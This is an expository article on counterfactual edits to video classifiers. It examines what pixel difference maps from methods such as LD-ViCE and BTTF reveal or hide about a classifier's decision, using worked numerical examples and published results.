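# Do counterfactual edits to video show only what the classifier uses? Difference maps, localisation and irrelevant change

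## Counterfactual edits and the question put to them

A video classifier is a trained model that takes a short clip and returns a label, such as the emotion on a speaker's face. A counterfactual edit is an altered version of the clip to which the classifier gives a different label that the editor chose in advance. Researchers use such edits to explain classifiers. If lowering the corners of a mouth changes the label from "angry" to "sad", the classifier presumably relies partly on the shape of the mouth.

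*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) shows a face video that a classifier labels Angry with 98% confidence, and two edited versions that the classifier labels Sad and Happy. The facial movements differ between the versions, and the paper presents those movements as the features behind the decision. *LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of edits and subtracts the original frames from the edited ones to produce a difference map, which shows how much each pixel changed in each frame. Its maps show changes at the brows, eyes and mouth, and in one case also around a microphone.

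The difference map doesn't show which of those changed pixels changed the classifier's answer. Most people would discount the microphone, and Varshney and colleagues attribute that patch to noise from the editing tool. They are probably right. But the clip comes from FERV39k, a collection of facial-expression videos whose scenes include interviews, speeches and talk shows, and a classifier trained on such material could in principle have come to rely on a link between microphones and certain emotions.

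### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier receives a video as three colour values for each pixel of each frame. The emotion classifier of Wang and colleagues takes 16 frames of 512 by 512 pixels, about 12.6 million numbers, and returns a score for each of the eight emotions in its training data. The emotion with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is the confidence. Between input and output, one part of the network turns pixels into features and another turns features into a label, as *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes for image models. People want explanations because these calculations don't come with a description they can read.

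Some models predict a quantity instead of a class. Varshney and colleagues also worked with EchoNet-Dynamic, a set of heart ultrasound videos from which the model predicts the ejection fraction (the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat).

The order of the frames can matter as much as their content. Wang and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Shape-Moving, in which an object moves up, down, left or right and the direction is the label. The classifier needs at least two frames, in order, to determine the direction.

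### Saliency maps and edits

The more familiar kind of explanation is a saliency map, which scores each pixel of the unedited video by its estimated influence on the output. Varshney and colleagues raise the common objection that a saliency map may highlight an object without showing whether one would have to add, remove, resize or recolour it to change the prediction. A counterfactual edit shows one such change by producing a video that gets a different prediction. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, likewise distinguishes regions that may be important from changes that would be needed.

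A saliency map computed from gradients depends only on the classifier and the video. A counterfactual edit gives more information, but it also depends on the generator that redraws the video, which changes some pixels for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

*Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (Kanehira, Takemoto and colleagues, 2018) describes an early video method that uses no generator. It explains why a video belongs to one class and not another by picking out things already in the video. For a pole vault, as against a long jump, the system might return the attribute "using pole" and a tube, meaning a box that follows a region through successive frames. To check a tube, the researchers blanked it out and ran the classifier again. On a dataset of Olympic sports, the probability of the original class fell in 89% of cases, against 76% when they blanked a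 square at the centre of the frame. The second figure is high because blanking almost anything prominent lowers the score. They also measured which of the likeliest rival classes gained probability. The class named in the explanation was among the top three gainers 62% of the time, against 45% for the central square. Because the method only selects parts of the existing video, it cannot show what a long jump would have looked like in the same stadium.

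### The task and its five criteria

Call the model whose decision needs explaining the target classifier, and write $f$ for it. Let $x_{\mathrm{f}}$ be the original video and $y'$ the chosen label. The task, roughly as Varshney and colleagues state it, is to find an edited video $x_{\mathrm{cf}}$, as close as possible to $x_{\mathrm{f}}$, such that

$$f(x_{\mathrm{cf}}) = y', \qquad y' \neq f(x_{\mathrm{f}}).$$

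When the model predicts a number, $y'$ is a target value. For the heart videos, Varshney and colleagues set a target of 35 when the predicted ejection fraction was 50 or more, and a target of 60 when it was lower. An edit succeeds if the model's prediction for the edited video is close to the target.

The equation constrains the classifier's output for the edited video as a whole, so an edit that repaints the mouth, the wall and the microphone satisfies it just as well as one that repaints only the mouth. Closeness to the original should favour the smaller edit, but there is no agreed way to measure it. One can count the changed pixels, add up the sizes of the changes, or ask whether a person would find the two videos similar, and these measures can rank the same two edits differently.

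Wang and colleagues spell out what a good video edit should satisfy, in five criteria:

- Validity: the target classifier assigns the edit to the chosen class.
- Proximity: the edit is "minimal, localized and confined to designated semantic factors", such as the action, and preserves the identity of the scene and its layout.
- Actionability: the change is one that a person could plausibly bring about, which rules out tweaks to individual pixels.
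- Realism: the result looks like a natural video of the same kind as the original.
- Spatiotemporal consistency: the changes hang together within frames and across them, with smooth and physically possible movement.

Of the five criteria, only validity depends on the target classifier. Researchers usually measure it with the flip rate, the share of edits that the classifier assigns to the intended class. The other four criteria compare the edit with the original video, with natural videos in general, or with human common sense.

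As worded, proximity already requires a localised edit, so a method that meets the criteria will tend to produce localised difference maps even when the classifier's decision rests on something spread across the whole frame. Somebody also has to designate the "semantic factors" beforehand. The same difficulty arises in image work, where *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims for localised edits that preserve "decision-irrelevant content". That aim is sensible, but an explanation is supposed to show which content is irrelevant to the decision.

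### How a generator makes an edit

Most of the direct evidence on video comes from two methods, LD-ViCE and BTTF. BTTF comes from *Back to the Feature*, a paper at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR. Both methods combine the same three components.

A diffusion model generates images or video by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real clips in small steps until almost nothing else remains, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new clip that resembles its training data. It can also start from a clip with only some noise added, in which case it keeps the coarse layout, which survives the noise, and generates new detail. A video diffusion model processes the frames together, which stops a generated face from flickering.

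Working directly on millions of pixel values is slow, so both methods also use a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the video into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder expands the latent back into a video. The pair is trained to reproduce its input and to arrange the latents so that neighbouring ones decode to similar videos. The diffusion model works in the latent space, which is the set of all possible latents. The encoder in LD-ViCE compresses the clip in time as well as in height and width. Each latent value therefore affects a patch of pixels over several frames, and a small change to the latent can alter much of the picture.

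Neither of these components has any connection to the target classifier. The classifier's gradient supplies one: for every number in the input, it gives the direction and strength with which a small nudge would move the output. At each denoising step LD-ViCE decodes a provisional clean video, runs the target classifier on it, works out which nudges would bring the answer nearer to the chosen label, and applies them to the latent. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the version common in image work, where the gradient shifts the denoiser's prediction of the noise. BTTF applies the signal at a different point, adjusting the starting noise over many rounds until the finished video gets the label. (Both video papers call the target classifier a black box, which is a little loose, since neither method works without gradients through it.)

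### Three sets of pixels

Both the classifier and the generator shape the finished edit, so it is easy to confuse three sets of pixels: those that changed, those whose change affected the classifier's output, and those the original decision depended on.

In a hypothetical case, a classifier labels a face angry because of a furrowed brow and a tight mouth. An edit towards "sad" loosens the mouth, reddens the skin around the nose and accidentally alters a microphone, but leaves the brow unchanged. (Varshney and colleagues report such redness in their edits towards sadness.) The looser mouth and the redness are together enough to change the label.

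| Region | Did it change? | Did its change move the output? | Did "angry" depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | yes | yes | yes |
| Brow | no | there was no change | yes |
| Nose | yes | yes | no |
| Microphone | yes | no | no |

A difference map shows only which regions changed, not which ones the classifier used to decide on "angry". Here the map correctly includes the mouth, but it omits the brow, which the classifier also used, and includes the nose, which contributed nothing until the edit reddened it.

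The missing brow is a realistic worry. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with images, considers a classifier that relies about equally on two features. A sparse edit changes only one of them, and because the other still supports the original class, whether the label flips is a matter of chance. Changing both flips the label reliably, but the edit is then no longer sparse. So when a sparse edit does flip such a classifier's label, the map may omit half of what the classifier uses.

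Even saying that a change "moved the output" needs some care, because changes can work in combination. Changes to the mouth and nose might flip the label together when neither would alone. A swap test, which copies some regions of the edit into the original video and runs the classifier again, can reveal this dependence. The difference map contains no classifier outputs, so it cannot show whether changes depend on each other in this way.

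### Two meanings of "spurious"

The word "spurious" has two nearly opposite meanings in the literature. Varshney and colleagues use it for noise that the diffusion process adds, which is irrelevant change because it appears in the edit but does not affect the target classifier's output. Wang and colleagues use it for a shortcut, a feature that the classifier uses even though it is not part of what the class means. When they asked for edits towards the class "kicking", the edited videos showed people stepping backwards and nobody kicking. Many of the "kicking" training clips contained a second person dodging the kick, and the classifier had evidently learned to treat stepping backwards as kicking.

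An explanation should leave out irrelevant change but keep shortcuts, which are often the most useful thing it can reveal. The two look alike to a viewer because each appears on a difference map as a bright patch in a place with no obvious bearing on the class. The microphone could be an example of either. Deleting whatever looks out of place would clean up the map but might also remove a shortcut.

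### Faithful and plausible

In their work on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, 2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify a model's outputs will sound convincing, but there is no guarantee that it describes the model. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge relies on a model's prediction of reoffending. The terms apply easily to video edits. An edit and its difference map are faithful if they match what the classifier responds to, and plausible if they match what a person would expect it to respond to.

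Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people drew, or by asking people directly. Faithfulness has no such reference for comparison, because nobody can observe the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

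Wang and colleagues argue that BTTF is faithful because the target classifier alone guides the search. This is partly right, since they give the generator a fixed text prompt that never names the target class ("This is a synthetic video", for Shape-Moving), so the prompt can't introduce an idea of what sadness or kicking looks like. But the classifier isn't the only guide. The first stage of the procedure reconstructs the original video without the classifier, and the second includes a term that keeps the edit's colour statistics close to the original's. More importantly, the classifier's guidance explains why the edit as a whole gets its new label, but the generator still has to draw every pixel of the new video, including those that don't affect the classifier's output.

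## What a difference map measures, and what movement does to it

Nearly every pixel of an edit differs at least slightly from the original, and four steps turn those differences into a picture. Take a frame of the edit and subtract the matching frame of the original, pixel by pixel and colour by colour. Drop the minus signs. Add up the three colour channels, so that each pixel has a single number. Then scale the numbers to a range of brightness or colour that a screen can show. For the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$ of frame $t$, the first three steps are

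$$D(t,h,w)=\sum_{c=1}^{3}\left|x_{\mathrm{cf}}(t,h,w,c)-x_{\mathrm{f}}(t,h,w,c)\right|.$$

Varshney and colleagues use this sum to build a mask, but they replace the original video with an unguided reconstruction, which is the original passed through the same generator with the same noise but without any signal from the target classifier. For the maps they print, they mention only the subtraction. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues give a colour scale, so readers can't tell how large a change a bright patch represents.

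The formula does not include the target classifier $f$, so the same two videos would give the same map whether $f$ used only the mouth or only the wall.

### What the display does to the numbers

An absolute difference map drops the minus signs, so it doesn't show the direction of each change. Suppose an edit reddens a nose, and one pixel there goes from red 0.5, green 0.4 and blue 0.3 to red 0.6, green 0.3 and blue 0.3. The absolute map gives that pixel a value of 0.2, and would also give 0.2 if the pixel had turned greener by the same amount. A signed map keeps the minus signs, but adding up the channels cancels the gain in red against the loss in green, which gives the pixel a value of zero. Signed maps therefore suit grey images such as X-rays and ultrasound, where plus means brighter and minus means darker. For colour video, a signed map would have to show each channel separately.

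Scaling matters at least as much. With colour values between 0 and 1, $D$ can range from 0 to 3. On a fixed scale with black at 0 and white at 3, a change of 0.06 is practically invisible. If the software instead sets white at the largest value in the clip, and that value is 0.06, the same pixel appears white. But if one pixel has an extreme value, this scaling pushes all the others towards black. Clipping the scale prevents that, but it makes every change above the cut-off look equal.

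Normalising each frame separately is the riskiest choice for video. Suppose the largest change in the first frame is 0.03, all of it noise, and the largest change in the tenth is 0.6. The first frame reaches 5% of full brightness if the whole clip shares one scale, but both frames reach 100% if each has its own. This would be a problem for BTTF, because its generator receives the first frame of the original as a starting image, so the two videos should be nearly identical there. Per-frame scaling would magnify any tiny differences until the first frame looked as heavily edited as the last.

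Comparing maps also requires a shared scale. Varshney and colleagues print maps of the unguided reconstruction, the guided edit and the masked edit side by side. If each map had its own scale, a map of small changes would look as strong as a map of large ones, and a reader could not judge how much of the change came from the classifier's guidance.

### Difference maps before video

The idea of explaining an image by what one would have to add to it comes largely from medical imaging. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, trained a network to produce the map directly. Their method, VA-GAN, takes an image $x$ from a patient and outputs a map $M(x)$ such that

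$$y = x + M(x)$$

looks like an image from a comparison group, for example people with a milder condition. A second network, the critic, learns to tell these altered images from real ones of the comparison group, which pushes the first network towards realistic changes. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of $M(x)$ keeps the changes small, so that the person's brain doesn't turn into somebody else's. The map is signed, and it can show that a structure has shrunk or grown, whereas a mask that blanks out a region can at best show where the relevant structure lies.

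Baumgartner and colleagues designed VA-GAN to make its maps without a classifier, because a classifier that can detect a disease from one strong sign may not use weaker signs that carry the same information. To test this, they generated 10,000 noisy images. Half were "healthy", and the other half represented patients and contained a square in the centre and a second square at either the lower right or the upper left. Saliency maps computed from a classifier's gradients concentrated on the central square, which was present in every patient. VA-GAN marked both squares. Its maps had a correlation of 0.94 with the true maps, compared with 0.36 for Integrated Gradients, a common gradient method, and 0.48 for class activation mapping, a coarser method based on the last feature layer.

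VA-GAN's map clearly describes the disease better, but it could well be a worse explanation of the classifier. If the classifier did use only the central square, a map that also marks the second square is wrong about the classifier. The correlation of 0.94 measures agreement with the class. Many later difference maps also leave it unclear whether they describe the class or explain the classifier.

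The brain scans in the same paper show that subtraction picks up irrelevant change even when no generator is involved. Fifty people in the test set had progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease between two scans. Baumgartner and colleagues aligned each person's scans and subtracted one from the other to map the observed change. VA-GAN's maps had a correlation of only 0.27 with these observed maps, though the next best method they tried reached just 0.13. They warn against relying on these figures because the observed maps also contain ordinary ageing, imperfect alignment and variations in image intensity.

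Later medical methods used the same scheme, but not always in the same order. According to *VALD-MD* (2024), a paper on diffusion models for diagnosis, ANT-GAN generates a healthy-looking version of a scan and takes the difference between the two, while VANT-GAN generates the difference map first and derives the healthy image from it.

The classifier came into the picture with methods such as Latent Shift, which Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, applied to chest X-rays. An autoencoder turns the X-ray into a latent $z$, and the method moves $z$ along the classifier's gradient in steps of different sizes $\lambda$:

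$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}.$$

Decoding each $z_\lambda$ gives a series of X-rays in which, for example, the heart gradually shrinks. The researchers play the series as a short animation. To get a single map, they subtract the unshifted reconstruction from every image and keep the largest absolute difference at each pixel. They also tried three other ways of reducing the series to one map, including taking the difference between its two extremes, and the results looked almost the same.

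Subtracting the reconstruction instead of the original X-ray keeps the autoencoder's blurring out of the map. But passing an X-ray through the autoencoder without any shift lowered the classifier's score by 0.12 on average when the condition was present. The autoencoder evidently removed some information that affected the score, and the map can't show it because both images in the subtraction lack it.

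Cohen and colleagues report that autoencoders with a larger latent produced maps that overlapped better with the boxes experts had drawn around the disease, but the animations behind those maps looked worse, with jerky changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. A map can therefore have its bright pixels in the right place even when the edit that produced it makes little sense, so one should be careful about judging maps by eye. One of the two radiologists in the study also remarked that the model often seemed to focus on the boundary of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself. That may be true, but subtraction would give the same impression whenever an edit makes a roughly uniform object larger or smaller, because the brightness then changes only along the outline.

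### Four regions and one score

A small invented example makes the gap between the size of a change and its effect easy to calculate. A classifier gives each of four regions of a frame a single value and computes

$$\text{score} = 3\cdot\text{eyes} + 2\cdot\text{mouth} + 0\cdot\text{microphone} + 1\cdot\text{wall} - 2.$$

The classifier outputs "sad" when the score is above 0 and "angry" otherwise. The original scores −0.9 and the edit scores +0.1, so the label changes from "angry" to "sad".

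| Region | Weight | Original | Edit | Change (what the map shows) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Microphone | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wall | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The difference map is brightest at the microphone, which contributed nothing, and blank at the eyes, which have the largest weight. A saliency map of the weights would show the eyes as brightest and the microphone at zero. Both maps are correct, but the saliency map measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each region, while the difference map measures how far the editor moved each region. Each region's contribution to this flip is the product of the two, shown in the last column, which a reader can't recover from the difference map alone.

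The flip depends on the wall, even though the wall has the smallest nonzero change and a low weight. The score had to rise by 0.9, and the change to the mouth raised it by only 0.8. Restoring the wall to its original value brings the score to −0.1, which is "angry" again, while restoring the microphone has no effect.

People often clean up such a map by keeping only the larger changes. A threshold of 0.3 keeps the mouth and the microphone and discards the wall, so the score falls to −0.1 and the flip is lost, while the one region that didn't matter survives. No other threshold does better. Anything below 0.2 keeps all three changes, and anything high enough to remove the microphone removes everything else first. (How often threshold masks undo flips on real videos is a matter for the discussion of masks.)

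A much smaller edit is also possible in this example. Raising the eyes by 0.31 and leaving the rest alone gives a score of +0.03, with less than a third of the first edit's total change. Its map would be bright at the eyes and blank everywhere else. A reader who saw only that map would conclude that the classifier relies on eyes, while a reader who saw only the first map would conclude that it relies on mouths and possibly microphones, even though both maps come from the same classifier and the same original.

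Multiplying the weight by the change works here because the score is a sum. In a real network, changes can affect the score in combination, and the last column would then have no single correct value for each region.

### A square that changes direction

Everything so far also applies to photographs. Movement causes a separate problem, because a difference map compares pixels at fixed positions and a moving object changes position.

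In a simple example, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels moves across a black background. It starts in columns 50 to 59 in both the original video and the edit, then moves 2 pixels per frame, to the right in the original and to the left in the edit. A direction classifier's output changes from "right" to "left".

| Frame | Square in the original | Square in the edit | Changed pixels | Where the map is bright |
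|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | columns 50–59 | columns 50–59 | 0 | nowhere |
| 1 | columns 52–61 | columns 48–57 | 80 | columns 48–51 and 58–61 |
| 2 | columns 54–63 | columns 46–55 | 160 | columns 46–53 and 56–63 |
| 3 | columns 56–65 | columns 44–53 | 200 | columns 44–53 and 56–65 |

Each bright pixel marks a place where one video has the square and the other doesn't. In frames 1 and 2 the middle of the map is blank because both videos have white pixels there, even though those pixels belong to squares moving in opposite directions. From frame 3 onwards the number of bright pixels stays at 200 and the two patches move apart.

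Swapping the two videos, so that the original moves left and the edit moves right, leaves the absolute map unchanged, since $|a-b|=|b-a|$. Someone who steps through the map can see two patches separating sideways and guess that one square went left and the other right, but can't tell which belongs to the edit. The map therefore doesn't show the direction of motion in each video, which is the only thing that decided the class.

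A signed map works better here. Subtracting the original from the edit makes the edit's square positive and the original's negative, and the positive patch moves left. But this reading depends on knowing that the square is brighter than its background. For a black square on white, the signs swap. For an actor in a patterned shirt in front of a bookcase, positive and negative values will mix within each patch, and the signed map is hardly easier to read than the absolute one.

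The size of the patches is also misleading, because an edit that does not change the class can produce a larger and more consistent map than one that does. If the square still moves right at the same speed but starts 10 pixels lower, it never overlaps the original square, so 200 pixels differ in every frame, or 800 over the first four frames. Reversing the direction changed only 440 pixels over the same frames.

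In one test, Wang and colleagues edited a video of a person saluting until the classifier labelled it "cheer". With the full method, the actor raises both arms on the spot. When they left out the first stage, which reconstructs the original video, the actor steps to the right before raising both arms. The classifier gave "cheer" a confidence of 0.98 in both cases, so the sidestep seems to have added nothing to that confidence. On a difference map, it would highlight the outline of the whole body in every later frame, and the arms would be a small part of the highlighted area.

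Heart videos raise a related difficulty, because the ejection fraction compares the ventricle's volume at two moments in the beat. A ventricle that holds 100 ml when full and 50 ml when contracted has an ejection fraction of 50%. An edit can lower that to 35% by leaving 65 ml in the contracted ventricle, or by filling it to only about 77 ml. The first edit brightens the map around contraction, and the second brightens it around filling. A correct model should give 35% for both because it responds to the ratio between the frames, which the map doesn't show because it only has values for individual frames.

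### Shape-Moving as a real case

Shape-Moving, the synthetic dataset in which the direction of movement is the label, is close to the example with the square. Wang and colleagues made 64,000 videos for it, 16,000 for each of the four directions. Every video has 65 frames of 224 by 224 pixels at 16 frames a second, about four seconds in all, and the object starts at an arbitrary position. (No single frame is supposed to give away the label, but a late frame probably carries a hint, since an object that has been moving left for four seconds tends to be further left. A hint of that kind wouldn't explain the 100% accuracy that their classifier reached.)

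They then edited a video labelled "down" into versions that the classifier labelled "left", "up" and "right". The generator starts from the original's first frame, so the object begins in the same place in each version and the paths separate from there, as they do with the square. The part of the objective that keeps the edit looking like the original hardly limits the path. It compares sums of products of the colour channels over a whole frame, and those sums stay the same when an object moves across a plain background. This was a sensible choice, since a penalty on changed pixels would have discouraged the edits the researchers wanted. But it means the number of changed pixels depends mainly on the object's size and how far the two paths diverge.

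Wang and colleagues present these edits as rows of frames and use difference maps only for the action and emotion classifiers. Rows of frames work better for Shape-Moving because they show that the object now goes left. A difference map would show two objects, and the reader would have to work out which was which.

### Comparing motion instead of pixels

One alternative is to calculate the motion in each video first and compare the results. The simplest version subtracts each frame from the next within the same video. When the white square moves right, a strip two pixels wide turns white at the square's right edge and another turns black at its left edge. In the edit, the white strip is on the left. The comparison works only if it keeps the signs of the differences, because without them both videos just show a pair of strips.

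Optical flow is more informative. It estimates how far and in which direction the image content at each pixel moves before the next frame. Between frames 0 and 1, the square moves 2 pixels to the right in the original and 2 pixels to the left in the edit, so the flow differs at all 100 of the square's pixels in frame 0, where the ordinary difference map is blank. Comparing flow pixel by pixel doesn't solve the problem of the square that started 10 pixels lower, because the moving pixels are in different places. That would require following each object and comparing the tracks. Flow estimates are also unreliable inside flat areas, such as the middle of a plain white square, where no movement is visible.

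Cohen and colleagues used optical flow on counterfactual edits of still images. They computed it along a series of generated X-rays to visualise what changed as the prediction for a mass in the chest went up or down. The series runs from weaker to stronger edits, and no time passes in the scene. A similar visualisation for video would show the flow from each original frame to the edited frame with the same number. For the square, it would show leftward arrows of 4, 8 and 12 pixels in frames 1 to 3.

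Work on saliency maps has gone further in separating motion from appearance. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, used a method that passes the classifier's output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They ran it on a 16-frame clip, then on frozen videos, each made by repeating one frame of the clip to full length. Subtracting the frozen results from the original result should leave the part due to motion. For a man doing pull-ups, the remainder was positive on his head and torso, negative on the metal frame and the background, and strongest at the top and bottom of the movement.

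Freezing the video removed the motion, but it also stopped the network from recognising pull-ups. The network classified four of the frozen frames as wall push-ups, golf swing and, twice, clean and jerk. The subtraction therefore compares the evidence for "pull-ups" in a clip the network recognised with the evidence for it in clips the network classified as something else. The researchers call the result an approximation and point out that the two parts don't add up to the original map.

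The next method from Hiley, Preece and colleagues, in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020), avoids frozen clips. It takes an ordinary saliency map of a video and measures how sharply each pixel's score changes from frame to frame. It keeps the scores where that change exceeds a threshold, four standard deviations in their experiments, and sets the rest to zero. This removes a tree that matters equally in every frame but keeps a swinging arm. They filter by changes in the saliency map rather than in the video because many things move without mattering to the classifier.

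As a check, they computed optical flow for 1,010 videos of human activities and counted what share of the highlighted pixels were moving. The filter raised that share from 28% to 41% for the map-passing method from the earlier paper, and from 28% to 36% for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heat maps. It left only about 10% of the total score for the map-passing method and 3% for Grad-CAM, and the researchers conclude that their network relied mostly on static context such as the background.

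That conclusion is plausible, but the check alone doesn't establish it. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, had the highest share of moving pixels, 47%, without any filter. Hiley and colleagues were suspicious of it because it agreed with the other two methods on less than 3% of the pixels. Cohen and colleagues give a stronger reason. When they replaced the weights of an X-ray classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, Guided Backpropagation kept producing nearly the same map long after much of the network had been randomised. A map can overlap well with the moving parts of a scene while depending little on the classifier. Camera movement complicates the check further, since it gives the whole background a flow.

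Both methods work on saliency maps of unedited videos. The maps in LD-ViCE and BTTF compare pixels, and neither paper applies these methods, or any other comparison of motion, to its counterfactual edits. The 2020 filter would also cause problems on difference maps. It would remove a wall that changed colour in the first frame and stayed that way, which is useful if the wall is irrelevant but harmful if the flip depended on it, as in the four-region example. It would keep a microphone that flickered. It would also keep both edges of the square that started 10 pixels too low, because those edges move in every frame, although the square's direction never changed.

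## Where irrelevant changes come from

Irrelevant changes can enter a counterfactual edit at almost every step, and their form depends on how the generator uses the original video. LD-ViCE adds noise to a compressed copy of the whole video and then removes the noise, so most of its irrelevant changes are small differences in texture. BTTF takes the first frame as a fixed input and generates the rest from noise, so it can also add whole movements that the new label doesn't need.

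### From original to edit in LD-ViCE

LD-ViCE first uses the encoder of CogVideoX, an existing text-to-video model, to compress the original video into a latent $\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\mathrm{f}})$. Compression discards fine detail that the decoder can't recover. Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned CogVideoX's denoiser on each of their datasets but left the autoencoder unchanged, so it was never adapted to ultrasound.

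The method then mixes the latent with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_S=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_S}\;\mathrm{Enc}(x_{\mathrm{f}})+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_S}\;\epsilon.$$

$S$ is the number of noising steps, and $\bar\alpha_S$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $S$ grows and sets how much of the original survives. The denoiser fills in the detail hidden by the noise based on what is typical of its training videos, so a strand of hair or a fold in a curtain can change slightly even if the classifier has no influence on the edit.

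The denoiser also receives a text prompt. For the emotion videos, Varshney and colleagues fill in a template with the scene and the target emotion, such as "showing an interview setting with a sad expression". The word "sad" can shift the video towards whatever accompanied that word in the training captions, so the redness around the nose in edits towards sadness could come from the prompt, the classifier or both. The prompt also names the setting, so it may change more than the face.

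The classifier comes in during denoising. At step $s$ the denoiser produces a slightly cleaner latent $\tilde z_{s-1}$ and an estimate $v_s$ of the fully clean latent, which LD-ViCE decodes into the provisional video for the classifier. The corrected latent is

$$z_{s-1}=\tilde z_{s-1}-\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_s}{\bar\alpha_s}}\;\lambda_c\,\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{Dec}(v_s)),\,y'\big).$$

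- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output for the provisional video is from the target $y'$. It is the squared error for the ejection fraction and the cross-entropy for emotions, which shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the target class rises.
- $\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the clean estimate. It points towards a higher loss, and the minus sign reverses it.
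- $\lambda_c$ sets the strength of the guidance. Varshney and colleagues chose 0.10 for the heart videos and 20 for the emotion videos.
- The square root makes the correction larger when more noise remains. It equals 2 when $\bar\alpha_s$ is 0.2, and about 0.33 when $\bar\alpha_s$ is 0.9.

After the last step, the decoder turns $z_0$ into the finished edit.

The square root gives the most weight to corrections from the noisiest steps. In those steps the provisional video is roughest and least like the clips the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's gradients are probably least reliable. Varshney and colleagues also warn that too large a $\lambda_c$ can introduce unrealistic structures or subtle artefacts.

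Even a good correction can have side effects. The gradient passes through the classifier and the decoder but not the denoiser, so it doesn't account for what the denoiser will do at the next step. Suppose a correction lifts the corners of a mouth. The denoiser may then raise the cheeks to match, because smiles and raised cheeks occur together in its training videos. The guidance would then have changed the cheeks even if the classifier ignores them.

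Wang and colleagues describe a remedy for noisy gradients from image work, called DVCE. It aligns the target classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier trained to resist tiny perturbations. This gives more meaningful edits, but they then partly reflect the second classifier, which nobody wanted to explain. (Some noisy-looking changes do move the target classifier's output. They raise a different problem, which belongs with the question of whether small changes are relevant.)

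### Telling the sources apart

The unguided reconstruction is a control. Varshney and colleagues keep the same random seed and use a sampling procedure that adds no new randomness, so any difference between the reconstruction and the original must come from the autoencoder, the denoiser or the prompt. The difference maps of these reconstructions show minor changes spread across the frame for faces, and fine-grained variations for heart videos. Difference maps therefore show changes even when the classifier had no influence on the video.

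This control can't separate the autoencoder's contribution from the denoiser's, and the description of the unguided pass doesn't specify which prompt it received. Because the control is unguided, it also lacks the side effects of guidance, so subtracting it from the edit would leave the raised cheeks in the map.

A second comparison better isolates the autoencoder's effect. Varshney and colleagues compared their edited heart videos with the originals and with copies that had only passed through the autoencoder. They used FVD, a distance between two sets of videos based on features from a separate video network, and FID, its counterpart for single frames. At the settings they chose, FVD was 412 from the originals and 47.3 from the autoencoder copies, while FID was 39.4 and 11.8, respectively.

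| Denoising steps | Guidance strength $\lambda_c$ | Average error in ejection fraction (points) | FVD to originals | FVD to autoencoder copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 3.09 | 376 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 2.54 | 386 | 27.0 |
| 15 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 392 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 412 | 47.3 |

FVD to the originals was already 376 at the weakest guidance setting, so guidance can't explain most of it. Another result supports this. When Varshney and colleagues restored the original pixels wherever the change was small, FVD to the originals fell as low as 60 while FVD to the autoencoder copies rose to 269, so videos with the original fine detail are evidently far from videos that have lost it.

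These distances aren't additive, so subtracting 47.3 from 412 doesn't give the autoencoder's share. The edits and the autoencoder copies also come from the same decoder and share its smoothness, which brings them closer together. The network behind FVD learned its features from videos of human actions, so FVD may be less reliable for ultrasound. Even so, the gap is so large that the autoencoder is very likely the main source of difference in the heart videos. It seems to change face videos much less, since the FVD between the emotion edits and their originals was only 28.1.

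In the last two rows of the table, raising the guidance parameter $\lambda_c$ from 0.08 to 0.10 reduced the average error by 0.08 points, which is negligible for edits meant to move the prediction by at least 10 points, but increased FVD to the autoencoder copies by about half. Much of the additional change probably had almost no effect on the model's output. The pattern was milder in the emotion videos. With 15 steps, the flip rate was already 1.00 at a strength of 20, and raising the strength to 30 increased FVD from 28.1 to 29.3.

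### Lost detail can matter to the classifier

Varshney and colleagues found that the heart model became less accurate on original videos that had only passed through the autoencoder, though they don't report how large the drop was. The blurring affects the whole frame and has nothing to do with the target class, but the lost detail must have affected at least some predictions, so it doesn't count as irrelevant change in those cases.

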